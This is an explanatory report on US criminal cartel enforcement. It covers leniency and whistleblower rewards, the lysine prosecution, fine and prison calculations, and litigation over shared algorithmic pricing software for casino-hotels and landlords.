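Override logs record when managers rejected a recommendation and sometimes why. A manager who writes "cut to $11 to win the school job from B" is competing. If such entries stop soon after a call from the vendor, an investigator would want to know what the vendor said. (Guests suing the Atlantic City casino-hotels rely partly on allegations about overrides.)

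Messages from the vendor come closest to traditional evidence of an agreement. It is ordinary salesmanship for the vendor to promise A that the program will improve its profits, but a message in which the vendor tells A that B will follow the recommended prices if A does could help prove the agreement between A and B that forms the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

Glad is probably right that these records will help prosecutors prove a case, but they are less useful for detecting a cartel. A builder can compare two firms' posted prices but cannot read their override logs. A grand jury can compel the firms to hand over the logs, but the Justice Department begins a criminal investigation only if it reasonably expects to find enough evidence of a cartel. Something else has to raise suspicion first, such as an unexplained rise in prices after several competitors adopt the same program, or an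 employee who reports what the program was for.

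## From investigation to sentence

Cartel members usually agree in conversation and write little down. The Justice Department says prosecutors therefore rely heavily on participants who cooperate and testify about what they told one another. To encourage them to come forward, the Department promises not to prosecute the first cartel member that confesses, and since July 2025 it has also paid people who report a cartel.

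### The race to confess

The Department calls its promise leniency. Only one company in each cartel can have it, and a company that comes early gets better terms.

The best terms, which lawyers call Type A leniency, go to a company that reports before the Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. *7-3.000*, the part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual on criminal antitrust enforcement, lists the conditions. The company must confess as a company, cooperate throughout the investigation, and use its best efforts to compensate the victims and improve its compliance programme. It must not have coerced anyone into joining or clearly been the cartel's leader. In return, the Division charges neither the company nor any current director, officer or employee who cooperates.

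A company can still qualify for leniency after an investigation has begun, known as Type B leniency, if the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it and decides that leniency would not be unfair to others. But its employees are no longer guaranteed protection, so an executive who took part has a personal reason to want the company to report early. Individuals can also apply for themselves before an investigation starts.

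A company's lawyer can ask the Antitrust Division for a marker, which holds the company's place in line for leniency while it investigates itself. The lawyer has to name the client and the industry and report some evidence of a crime. Nobody else can get a marker for the same cartel in the meantime. The Division then issues a conditional leniency letter, and normally a final one after the last prosecution ends.

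Suppose each of the two gravel firms has overcharged its customers by $3 million. If firm A confesses first, it repays the $3 million and owes no fine. If it stays silent and the government catches the cartel, it pays a $10 million fine and $9 million in treble damages. With a 10 per cent chance that investigators find the cartel on their own, silence costs A $1.9 million on average, less than confessing would. But if A also sees a 20 per cent chance that B will confess first, its chance of being caught rises to 28 per cent and the average cost of silence to $5.3 million. Even a 7 per cent chance that B will confess makes confession the cheaper choice. B can do the same sum about A. (The example ignores the future profits that A gives up by ending the cartel.)

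The Department tightened the conditions for leniency in April 2022. According to JD Supra, the 1993 policy required a company to end its part in the cartel promptly after discovering it. The new policy also requires the company to report promptly. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, warned companies against "sitting on their hands" after detecting a crime. Powers and Goldman (2023), in *Remediation, Compliance, and Restitution Under the New Leniency Policy*, point out that a company must also make its best efforts to remedy the harm before it receives even the conditional letter.

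Under the old rule a company could stop colluding, keep quiet, and confess only if a rival seemed about to. The new rule removes that option, but it also makes leniency less certain. A company's lawyers may need months to find out whether a salesman's odd email reflects an agreement, and the policy does not specify how many days a company has to report "promptly". A company that fears it has already waited too long may decide to say nothing.

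Customers can still sue a company that has leniency, but a 2004 statute, which Congress made permanent in 2020, reduces what the company owes them. Ordinarily, each cartel member is liable for three times the loss the whole cartel caused. Suppose A, B and C each overcharged their customers by $10 million. The customers could collect the full $90 million from any one of them, and under a 1981 Supreme Court decision, that company could not make the other two contribute. If A has leniency and gives the customers satisfactory help with their case, it owes only $10 million, the loss on its own sales. B and C remain liable for the other $80 million.

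### Paying the person who reports

The rewards announced in July 2025 are for individuals who voluntarily provide original information that leads to at least $1 million in criminal fines or other recoveries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program*. The Division decides whether to pay, but the presumptive amount is 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. On a $20 million fine that would be $3 million to $6 million, more than most sales managers could expect to earn from a cartel.

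The Division runs the programme with the Postal Service, so the crime must affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). The first award suggests that this requirement is easy to meet. In January 2026 the Division paid $1 million to a whistleblower whose report led to a case against EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* identifies the postal connection as documents the conspirators sent by mail. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, called this an expansive reading that could reach any business using the mail to buy or sell. A cartel that did everything by email might still fall outside the programme.

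EBLOCK had bought another auction platform in November 2020. Employees there conspired with a second company to cap what either would bid for certain cars, and the two shared the cars they bought. To raise the price when they resold the cars, they used software that placed fake bids in the names of real dealerships. EBLOCK did not immediately stop the scheme, which continued until February 2022. It agreed to a $3.28 million fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but normally drop them later if the company keeps its promises. The reward was about 30 per cent of the fine, the top of the range.

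A company that finds a cartel inside a business it is buying can avoid this outcome if it reports the cartel before the purchase closes and agrees to delay the closing. Under the leniency policy, prosecutors then presume that they will not charge the buyer.

Rewards also put pressure on companies already in a cartel. Once an employee reports the cartel, the company can no longer get Type A leniency, because the Division has already heard about the cartel from another source. Omeed Assefi, then the Division's deputy for criminal enforcement, said that "the race is faster now". JD Supra's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces First-Ever Whistleblower Reward* reports that he also described "a frenzy of people coming forward". But an employee may skip the company's compliance office, which could have stopped the cartel sooner. A federal statute forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report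 antitrust crimes, but it does not protect anyone who planned or initiated the crime.

Defense lawyers can also question a paid informant's credibility, because jurors may wonder whether someone who stands to collect millions remembers the conversations accurately. That doubt matters much less if the conversations were recorded.

### Recording the lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed. The American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) began selling it in 1991, and the price fell steeply as ADM took customers from Asian producers. ADM and its Asian rivals then began meeting to raise the price. In November 1992 Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, told an FBI agent about the meetings.

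Whitacre secretly recorded his colleagues and competitors for more than two years, and the FBI filmed some of the meetings in hotel rooms. The producers agreed on prices and assigned each company a share of total sales. They reported their sales to one another, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This removed most of the profit from cheating. They also set up a trade association to give themselves an innocent reason to meet.

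The recordings were lawful because Whitacre, who took part in the conversations, had consented to them. The FBI could not obtain a wiretap for an antitrust crime until 2006, when Congress added these crimes to the wiretap statute. Agents can now use wiretaps as well as informants, undercover officers, search warrants and requests to foreign governments.

Agents searched ADM's offices in June 1995. In August 1996 two Japanese producers, a Korean company's American subsidiary and their executives agreed to pay more than $20 million in total. In October ADM pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $100 million, then the largest antitrust fine in history. Of that, $70 million was for lysine and $30 million for a separate conspiracy over citric acid, which food and drink makers use.

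Whitacre was a poor witness, because he had stolen at least $9 million from ADM while working for the FBI, and he lost the immunity prosecutors had promised him. In 1998 a jury convicted him of price fixing alongside Michael Andreas, ADM's vice-chairman, and another executive, Terrance Wilson. The jurors did not need to believe Whitacre, because they could watch the executives making the agreement on video. Andreas and Wilson each received two years in prison, and the judge lengthened both sentences after an appeals court ruled that she had underestimated their roles.

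### From a tip to a verdict

When the Antitrust Division receives a tip, it can open a preliminary inquiry. It first considers whether there is reason to suspect a violation, how much commerce is affected, whether another agency is already investigating, and whether the case is worth the staff time. If the inquiry turns up more evidence, prosecutors ask for authority to use a grand jury, which can compel documents and testimony. If they have a lot of evidence at the outset, they can skip the preliminary inquiry.

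Defense lawyers usually try to persuade prosecutors not to indict. A suspect has no right to meet with prosecutors, but the Division generally grants a meeting with the investigating staff and their managers if the suspect's lawyers have engaged with the investigation. Meetings with the head of the Division are rare.

At trial the government must prove the three elements of the crime: that the conspiracy existed, that the defendant knowingly joined it, and that it was connected to interstate or foreign commerce. A defendant can join without helping to set up the agreement. For example, a new sales manager at a paving company joins the conspiracy if he learns that his predecessor took turns winning contracts with a rival and then submits the next cover bid. The connection to commerce can be fairly modest, such as asphalt crossing a state line on its way to the road.

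Because the agreement itself is the crime, prosecutors do not have to prove that it worked, that it did any harm, that the defendant intended to defraud, or that anyone acted to carry it out. *Gypsum* made intent an element of the crime, but knowingly joining a naked agreement satisfies it.

Prosecutors usually present much of this evidence anyway. Secret meetings and calls before a bid help show that there was an agreement. Code words and deleted messages can persuade a jury that the participants knew they were doing wrong, and victims can explain what the cartel cost them. The labor-market acquittals suggest that it is risky to prove only what the law requires.

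The government has five years to bring charges. The period starts when the conspiracy ends, so the government can still prosecute an old agreement if its members kept following it. Brent Brewbaker began rigging his company's bids in 2009, but the scheme continued until 2018, so the grand jury that indicted him in 2020 was within the limit. If a member leaves early, its five years start when it leaves. To leave, it has to do something definite, such as telling the other members that it is out, rather than quietly lose interest.

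### How large a fine

The maximum fine is $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and an individual can also go to prison for up to ten years. Congress set these limits in 2004, but a separate statute allows a larger fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. The penalties for individuals apply to employees as well as owners. *Erosion Control Company and Employees Convicted in Criminal Antitrust Case* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the jury in the Oklahoma City trial of August 2026 convicted Dale Biscoe, who owned part of Sioux Erosion Control, and Randall Shelton, who worked there.

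Judges set fines within the maximum by starting from the federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory. Under guideline 2R1.1, a company's fine depends on the volume of affected commerce, meaning the company's own sales that the cartel affected. The base fine is 20 per cent of that volume, so a company with $200 million in affected sales would have a base fine of $40 million.

The court then multiplies the base fine according to a culpability score. Every company starts at 5. If it has at least 200 employees and senior managers took part, the score rises by 3, to 8. A score of 8 gives multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2, so the recommended range is

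$40 million × 1.6 = $64 million to $40 million × 3.2 = $128 million

If the company cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, its culpability score can fall by 2 points. The multipliers then drop to 1.2 and 2.4, and the fine range becomes $48 million to $96 million. A company therefore still has a reason to cooperate after another has secured leniency.

The 20 per cent is a shortcut that lets the court avoid a long argument about what prices would have been without the cartel, though the parties can still argue over which sales to count. The Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, estimated that the average cartel gains 10 per cent of the selling price. It doubled this figure because some buyers stop buying at the higher price, so buyers lose more than the cartel gains.

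The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective November 1, 2026, raised the antitrust guideline's thresholds to account for inflation but did not change the 20 per cent figure. They also raised the amounts in a general table that sets a company's base fine by the seriousness of its offence. For the company in the example, the new table gives only $1.5 million. The court uses the larger base, so the base fine remains $40 million.

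### Going above $100 million

The top of that range, $128 million, is above the $100 million maximum. To reach it, prosecutors need the statute that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss, and they cannot use the 20 per cent shortcut to establish that gain or loss. Since *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum fine, unless the defendant admits it.

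Prosecutors would have to prove a gain or loss of more than $50 million to get a fine above $100 million, and $64 million to reach the top of the range. On $200 million of sales, those amounts are overcharges of 25 and 32 per cent. If the cartel raised prices by the 10 per cent that the Commission assumed, the overcharge is only $20 million, and the maximum fine stays at $100 million.

The other members' gains can help prosecutors reach the threshold. In 2012 a jury convicted AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of display panels, and found that the conspirators had together gained at least $500 million. The judge fined the company $500 million. A federal appeals court upheld the fine in 2014, ruling that the government could count all the conspirators' gains, not only AU Optronics's. In the example, if the cartel's members together sold $600 million at a 10 per cent overcharge, their gain would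 be $60 million and the maximum fine $120 million.

Most very large fines come from plea agreements, in which the company accepts the figure and prosecutors don't have to prove it. ADM's $70 million lysine fine in 1996 came from such an agreement. It was seven times the ordinary maximum of $10 million, the most prosecutors could have obtained without relying on gain or loss.

### How long in prison

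For individuals, the offence level depends partly on the volume of affected commerce, and a table converts that level into a recommended prison term. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *§2R1.1. Bid-Rigging, Price-Fixing or Market-Allocation Agreements Among Competitors* (2013) starts at level 12 and adds 1 for rigged bids. Commerce of $200 million adds 8, so a manager who fixed prices on that scale and had no criminal record would be at level 20, with a recommended sentence of 33 to 41 months before any reduction for pleading guilty.

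The 2026 amendments matter more for individuals than for companies. On $120 million of commerce, a manager used to receive 8 extra levels and would now receive 6, because the threshold for 8 has risen from $100 million to $150 million. The recommended sentence falls to between 27 and 33 months.

The Justice Department typically asks for prison. Its policy cites the Sentencing Commission's stated intent that judges not use alternatives such as community confinement to keep antitrust offenders out of prison. Judges can still go below the sentencing guidelines range, and often have reasons to, such as a defendant's age or cooperation.

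### Repaying victims and losing contracts

Restitution is not mandatory for a Sherman Act offence, but a court may order it if a plea agreement includes it. Prosecutors consider it particularly when the victim is a government body or the defendant cannot afford both a fine and repayment. Restitution is mandatory for fraud, however, so a defendant such as Eduardo Lopez, whom a jury convicted of both wage fixing and wire fraud, can face a large order.

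A convicted company may also lose its right to bid for government work. Federal agencies can debar a contractor, usually for up to three years, and the U.S. Department of Justice tells officials in training slides that debarment after a conviction is "often a foregone conclusion". For a paving company that earns nearly all its money from public roads, three years without federal contracts could be worse than the fine. Debarment also leaves the government with fewer bidders, and in a county with three paving companies, excluding two would give the third a monopoly.

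Customers can then sue for three times their losses, using the conviction as evidence, and so can the federal government when it was the buyer. Customers normally have four years to sue, but this period is paused during a government case and for a year afterwards, so they can wait to see what prosecutors prove.

Federal law generally lets only direct buyers recover damages from a cartel. Suppose a builder buys gravel at a cartel's inflated price and passes the cost on to a family buying a house. Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), the family generally cannot claim federal damages, because the Supreme Court did not want judges to trace an overcharge through each later sale. Many states let the family sue under state law, so a cartel can face claims from both the builder and the family for the same gravel.

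### Whether any of this deters

Courts sentenced only eight individuals under the antitrust guideline in fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026). That number excludes companies and people convicted only of related crimes such as fraud. Corporate fines vary enormously from year to year because a few international cartels account for most of the money. They reached about $3.6 billion in fiscal 2015, when several banks pleaded guilty to rigging currency markets. According to JD Supra, both fines and the number of companies coming forward fell for several years before the 2022 changes.

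Neither trend shows whether enforcement works. Confessions will fall if penalties deter cartels, because fewer companies will have anything to confess, but they will also fall if companies decide that leniency is not worth the cost of the lawsuits that follow. The economist Nathan Miller tried to separate these effects in a 2009 study of the 1993 leniency policy. Better detection should first raise the number of cartels discovered, as existing ones come to light, and then lower it if fewer companies start new ones. Miller found this pattern. It is probably the best evidence that leniency deters cartels, although discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels had become better at hiding.

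The dispute over fines is largely about arithmetic. A company that cares only about money will join a cartel if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The table compares full treble damages with much smaller settlements for the company with $200 million of affected commerce and a $64 million fine. The settlements are 37 per cent of the customers' actual losses, the median that John Connor and Robert Lande found in a study of 71 cartel cases. The last column shows the chance of being caught at which the cartel stops being profitable.

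| Overcharge | Gain | Paid to customers | Fine plus payments | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | $20 million | $60 million (treble) | $124 million | 16 per cent |
| **10 per cent** | $20 million | $7.4 million (settlement) | $71.4 million | 28 per cent |
| **25 per cent** | $50 million | $150 million (treble) | $214 million | 23 per cent |
| **25 per cent** | $50 million | $18.5 million (settlement) | $82.5 million | 61 per cent |

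If customers collected treble damages, a modest chance of being caught would deter either cartel. With typical settlements, the cartel that overcharges by 25 per cent remains profitable unless it is more likely than not to be caught. The fine does little to change this, because it is based on sales and stays at $64 million however much the cartel raises its prices.

Connor and Lande think that American penalties are far too low, partly because they put the typical overcharge above 20 per cent, more than twice the 10 per cent that the Commission assumes. The economists Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected similar data for bias and arrived at about 16 per cent. Even at that level, the Commission's assumption seems out of date. In 2014 the Commission listed the antitrust fine provisions for study (American Antitrust Institute, 2014), but the base fine remains 20 per cent of the affected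 commerce.

The chance of being caught is harder to estimate. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard calculated in 1991 that it was at most 13 to 17 per cent a year. At 15 per cent a year, a cartel that lasted five years would have a 56 per cent chance of being caught, enough to deter three of the four cartels in the table. But Bryant and Eckard could study only cartels that the government had caught, so the chance for all cartels is probably lower.

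The managers who make a cartel agreement may earn a bonus from the higher prices and leave before the shareholders pay the fine. The Department calls prison and other penalties for individuals "the single most effective deterrent". In 2010, Douglas Ginsburg, a federal judge, and Joshua Wright, a law professor, argued that ever larger corporate fines had done little to stop cartels, and proposed barring the managers responsible from similar jobs. Managers probably fear prison more than a fine on their employer, but with only eight people sentenced in a year, they might reasonably think the risk is small.

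Rewards could change that by giving every colleague who knows about the cartel a reason to report it. A 2012 experiment by Maria Bigoni and three other economists offers some support for this. Participants played competing firms that could form cartels and report them. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but did not lower the prices that the remaining ones charged. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that still formed were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when a player who reported received a reward paid from the others' fines. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, because the American programme pays employees instead of firms, and an employee risks a career as well as a share of the profits.

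## Competitors who use the same pricing software

Competitors sometimes agree on prices and then use software to charge them. David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, agreed in April 2015 to plead guilty to this kind of price fixing. The head of the Antitrust Division, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, called the case the Division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce.

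Topkins's employer and its rivals already used commercial pricing software, which collected competitors' prices for a poster on Amazon and applied rules the seller had chosen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, the *Information* (2015), Topkins discussed prices with other sellers from about September 2013, and they agreed to fix the prices of certain posters and to use particular algorithms to coordinate their price changes. Topkins then wrote code to make his company's software follow the agreement. The sellers exchanged information on prices and sales, partly to check that everyone was complying.

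Sellers who agree not to undercut each other would need to change the rules their pricing programs follow. In an invented example, two sellers offer the same poster for $12, and each has told its program to charge a cent less than the cheapest competitor. The first program drops its price to $11.99, the second drops to $11.98, and they continue until they reach the lowest price that one of the sellers will accept. If the sellers instead tell their programs to match each other and undercut only outsiders, the price stays at $12 until an outsider offers less.

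The case involved little money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) put the volume of affected commerce at $575,000. The guidelines set an individual's fine at 1 to 5 per cent of that volume, but never less than $20,000, so Topkins faced a range of $20,000 to $28,750. Prosecutors promised to recommend the minimum. According to the Department of Justice's *E-Commerce Exec and Online Retailer Charged with Price Fixing Wall Posters*, they also indicted the British seller Trod and Daniel Aston, a director of the company.

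The sellers had agreed in conversation, so prosecutors did not have to infer an agreement from how the software worked. Customers who sue over shared pricing software usually have no evidence of such conversations. Their evidence is that competitors licensed the same program from the same vendor and that prices then rose. Renters filed the first of these suits in October 2022, according to *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026).

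### The Las Vegas licences

Cendyn licenses pricing software to casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City. Guests in both cities sued Cendyn and the hotels. According to the guests, each hotel continuously supplies the software with prices and occupancy, and the software recommends a rate for each room at least once a day. They say the recommended rates can go straight into the hotel's booking system, and only employees with special permission can change them.

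The Las Vegas guests originally made two claims. The first was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its recommendations, which would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The trial judge found too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests dropped this claim on appeal. They kept the second claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room prices.

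The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025). The court accepted that each licence was an agreement but held that none restrained trade in hotel rooms.

One of his reasons was that the licences did not change the hotels' incentives. If several hotels hire the same market research firm and learn that guests will pay to sleep late, all of them may start charging for a late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others. A rule against hiring a competitor's adviser would force some hotels to hire a worse one or do without.

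The licences also left the hotels free to compete, since a hotel could reject a recommended rate or use other software as well. A hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or wanted to save work. As for the higher prices, a firm can raise its prices independently in a competitive market. Bea wrote that under the guests' theory, a hotel that hired a painter for its dining room might have to defend its room rates in court.

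His account of Cendyn's relationship to the hotels is less convincing. He held that the relationship was not even vertical, because pricing software is not an input to a hotel room. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, but a tax adviser does not tell a hotel what to charge for a room. The stronger ground for the decision is that the licences let each hotel set its own rates.

Bea wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" violate Section 1 if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations, even non-binding ones. He said the analysis might change if Cendyn shared hotels' confidential information among its clients, which the guests had not alleged. He did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives an outsider binding control over its prices. In November 2025, the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to LexBlog, and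 the Supreme Court declined to review it on April 20, 2026.

### What the Atlantic City guests allege

The Atlantic City guests did allege that Cendyn combined the hotels' data. In their account, the software uses current, nonpublic prices and occupancy from each hotel and its competitors to calculate each hotel's rates several times a day, then loads them automatically. The hotels accept these rates 90 per cent of the time. Managers may override them only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scores each hotel on how often its managers do.

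The guests say all the hotels were using the software by mid-2018. Before then, the hotels set rates independently and often kept them low to attract gamblers. Between 2017 and 2019 their combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them, though some of that increase presumably reflects general inflation. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, does not fit the pattern, because its rates showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

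Judge Karen Williams dismissed the suit in September 2024. The hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years and kept the final say over their rates, and she found that the complaint never clearly alleged that Cendyn pooled their data. Kully and Kadoura quote her criticism that the guests had used "linguistic equivocation" to imply pooling without alleging it.

### How the appeals court inferred an agreement

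On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated the suit. Judge Theodore McKee had to assume the guests' allegations were true and decide whether those allegations made an agreement among the hotels plausible. He read the complaint as alleging that the software did pool the hotels' private data.

McKee began with the hotels' argument that decisions to license the software, spread over fourteen years, could not be parallel conduct. He replied that the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began with the licences. In his view, the hotels acted in parallel by continuing to use the software to set rates during the same period, while their rates rose together and their occupancy fell. He added that the software might have become capable of coordinating prices long after the first hotel licensed it. That answers the objection about dates, but the first hotel to sign up can hardly have relied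 on competitors that had not yet done so. The guests will need evidence that this hotel later began to set prices on the understanding that the others would follow the software too.

McKee then considered the plus factors, including motive. The guests pointed to the hotels' heavy debts and weak cash flow after the 2008 recession, and to a concentrated market that was hard to enter. McKee acknowledged that motive and acts against self-interest may show only that a few large sellers are watching one another. He thought casino-hotels were different because they also lose a gambler when a room is empty. In 2017 Atlantic City's casino-hotels took about 72 per cent of their revenue from gambling and 11 per cent from rooms. A hotel losing guests should therefore have cut its rates unless it was confident that its competitors would keep theirs high. He wrote that this supported an inference of collusion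 and that "we can think of no other explanation."

Tacit coordination is another explanation. Suppose a hotel with 1,000 rooms charges $125 and fills 800 of them, and each guest brings in $60 from gambling after the cost of cleaning the room. The hotel earns $148,000 a night. If it alone cuts its rate to $100 and fills every room, it still collects $100,000 for the rooms but has 200 more guests, so it earns $160,000. If its competitors match the cut and it fills only 900 rooms, it earns $144,000.

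The formula from the gravel example applies here. Keeping the rate at $125 pays if the discount factor is at least (160 − 148) / (160 − 144), or 0.75. The factor is close to 1 for hotels that can see each other's rates online and change their own overnight. Gambling makes a price cut more tempting, as McKee said, but a hotel that expects its competitors to respond quickly may still hold its rate without any promise from them.

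The guests' case therefore depends mainly on the last kind of plus factor, evidence of a traditional conspiracy. They allege that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on everyone's private data, and knew that the others knew this too. Cendyn allegedly told the hotels that if they all used the software, each would be able to charge significantly more than it could by pricing alone. One of its executives had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". If the guests can prove that Cendyn gave those assurances and that the hotels relied on them, Cendyn's role would resemble that of Toys "R" Us in the toy makers' boycott.

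Williams had wanted a fuller account of how the hotels' information passed through the algorithm. McKee thought this meant asking guests to explain secret software before they could see it. He treated the alleged data exchange as further support for inferring an agreement.

The hotels' strongest defence was that they could reject any rate. McKee answered with the rule from *Socony-Vacuum* that firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always charge the agreed prices. He accepted that the claim might fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommended rates. But the guests alleged that the hotels followed the recommendations 90 per cent of the time and that practical obstacles made the software hard to override.

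The 90 per cent acceptance rate may be weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to describe Cendyn's clients in general. The Las Vegas guests quoted the same number from Cendyn's marketing. If a hotel in a town where no competitor uses the software accepts recommendations just as often, the rate shows only that hotels find the advice useful or convenient. Records of how often the Atlantic City hotels overrode the recommendations would be more informative.

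### Do the two decisions conflict?

Lawyers disagree about whether the appeals courts' decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a split between the courts in "a nearly identical case". Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the decisions largely reconcilable, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of a horizontal agreement and had not alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Arnold & Porter also points to the tighter limits on overrides in the Atlantic City complaint, but this difference is one of degree, since the Las Vegas complaint mentioned override permissions too.

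The two courts largely agree on the law. Both would condemn an agreement among hotels to follow the software's recommendations, and McKee accepted that pricing algorithms are not inherently wrong. The courts differ more in how suspicious they are of the software. Kully and Kadoura note that McKee drew on general observations about pricing algorithms that were not in the complaint, and think this probably made him less critical of the guests' allegations.

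McKee wrote that pricing algorithms "tend to rely on the collective input of data" and counted this in the guests' favour, although he said he was assuming nothing about how Cendyn's software works. Many pricing programs, however, use only one client's records and public prices. Better software also doesn't always help a cartel. The Third Circuit opinion cites a study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can make a firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when buyers are willing to pay high prices.

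Cendyn's software should either pool private data in both cities or in neither, unless Cendyn configured it differently. If it does not pool the data, the Atlantic City guests' central allegation fails. If it does, the Las Vegas guests may have given up a claim that could have survived.

The Atlantic City case has returned to the trial court (A&O Shearman, *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels*, 2026). To reach a jury, the guests will need evidence that tends to exclude independent action, the standard set in *Matsushita*.

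In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) expected the hotels to ask for Supreme Court review. The justices might take the case because of the opposite results on similar facts, but the Court often waits for a case with a full factual record and may want to hear from more appeals courts first. Trial judges also remain divided. In March 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, another algorithmic pricing suit, according to Arnold & Porter.

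### Which test applies

Courts also disagree about whether to apply the per se rule or the rule of reason once customers show an agreement. The dispute arose in lawsuits over apartment rents. Renters in a Tennessee class action accused landlords of colluding through software from RealPage, which the federal government later sued as well. In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the renters' main claims proceed. As Kully and Kadoura recount, he found that the best evidence of a horizontal agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data, knowing that RealPage would require the same from competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. But he applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

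A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik in Washington State applied the per se rule to similar claims against landlords who used software from Yardi. He described them as allegedly using Yardi to combine their sensitive data and "calculate the supracompetitive rental rate each participant would utilize".

The choice between the rule of reason and the per se rule can decide a case. Suppose landlords who share a pricing program own 30 per cent of a city's apartments, and renters sue. Under the rule of reason, the renters must show which apartments compete with one another and that the agreement harmed competition among them. They will need economists, and the landlords' economists may reply that the program filled empty apartments faster. Under the per se rule, renters who prove the agreement can skip that dispute, but they must still prove their own losses to collect damages.

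One argument for the rule of reason is that judges should not condemn a new practice before they understand its effects. Another is that the software vendor does not compete with its clients. But the Second Circuit applied the per se rule to Apple in the e-book case, even though Apple did not compete with the publishers. The Justice Department has maintained under both the Biden and Trump administrations that algorithmic price fixing can be illegal per se, according to Goerlich and colleagues.

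The disagreement comes partly from uncertainty about what the landlords agreed to do. Crenshaw's best evidence concerned data exchange, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason. Lasnik's description includes a rate that every participant would use, which sounds like ordinary price fixing.

The per se rule seems right for an agreement to charge the recommended rent. *Socony-Vacuum* already covers agreements on a pricing formula, and it should still apply if a computer applies the formula or the landlords cannot read it. In *BMI*, composers sold a joint licence that needed a common price. Landlords cannot easily rely on that case because each rents out its own apartments, and a program can advise a landlord without any promise about what its competitors will charge.

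In another Yardi case, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California state court ruled for the defendants before trial. It found that the software did not combine competitors' nonpublic data to suggest rents, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. The case arose under California law, so it does not settle the federal question. Lasnik was ruling on the complaint and had to accept the renters' description of the software, while the California court could examine evidence of how it worked. Yardi has consistently denied using confidential competitor data and says its recommendations rely on the client's own information and public market data, PYMNTS reported.

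According to LexBlog, twenty-six landlords in the Tennessee case agreed to settlements worth $141.8 million, which the court preliminarily approved in November 2025. Those landlords will probably never have to defend the software at trial under either test.

### From a shared spreadsheet to a shared promise

The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting the Atlantic City hotels, worried that the guests' theory would also apply to ordinary business tools. It asked whether petrol stations would violate antitrust law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. It asked the same about retailers that buy pricing surveys from the same firm and manufacturers that plan production with the same forecasting software.

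McKee called the warning "well taken" but thought the examples left out most of what the guests had alleged. They alleged that Cendyn's software collected private data from competing hotels and returned it to them as recommended rates, which each hotel could charge without fear that the others would undercut it. He borrowed a comparison that Maureen Ohlhausen made in 2017, when she was acting chair of the FTC. She asked whether it would be acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, and said that if it wasn't, it probably wasn't acceptable for an algorithm either.

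Comparing the software to Bob makes its role easier to understand, but Bob's advice does not prove that his clients agreed to take it. He might advise each of them separately, and some might ignore him. A court would still have to ask what each client knew about the others and whether its decision to follow his advice depended on theirs.

Firms A and B each download the same free spreadsheet, which adds 20 per cent to the cost of a tonne. A's cost is $10 and B's is $9, so A charges $12 and B charges $10.80. If they chose the formula independently, they have no agreement, and either can change it at any time. If they agreed that both would use it, they are price fixing, even though their prices differ.

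**A program that reads only public prices.** A vendor sells both firms software that checks their websites and recommends matching the higher price. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, the firms would not violate Section 1 by licensing this program independently, even if prices rose. That may not reassure builders, since the program could make tacit coordination easier. But using public data does not protect firms that have an agreement, as in the Topkins case, where the software read prices that any shopper could see.

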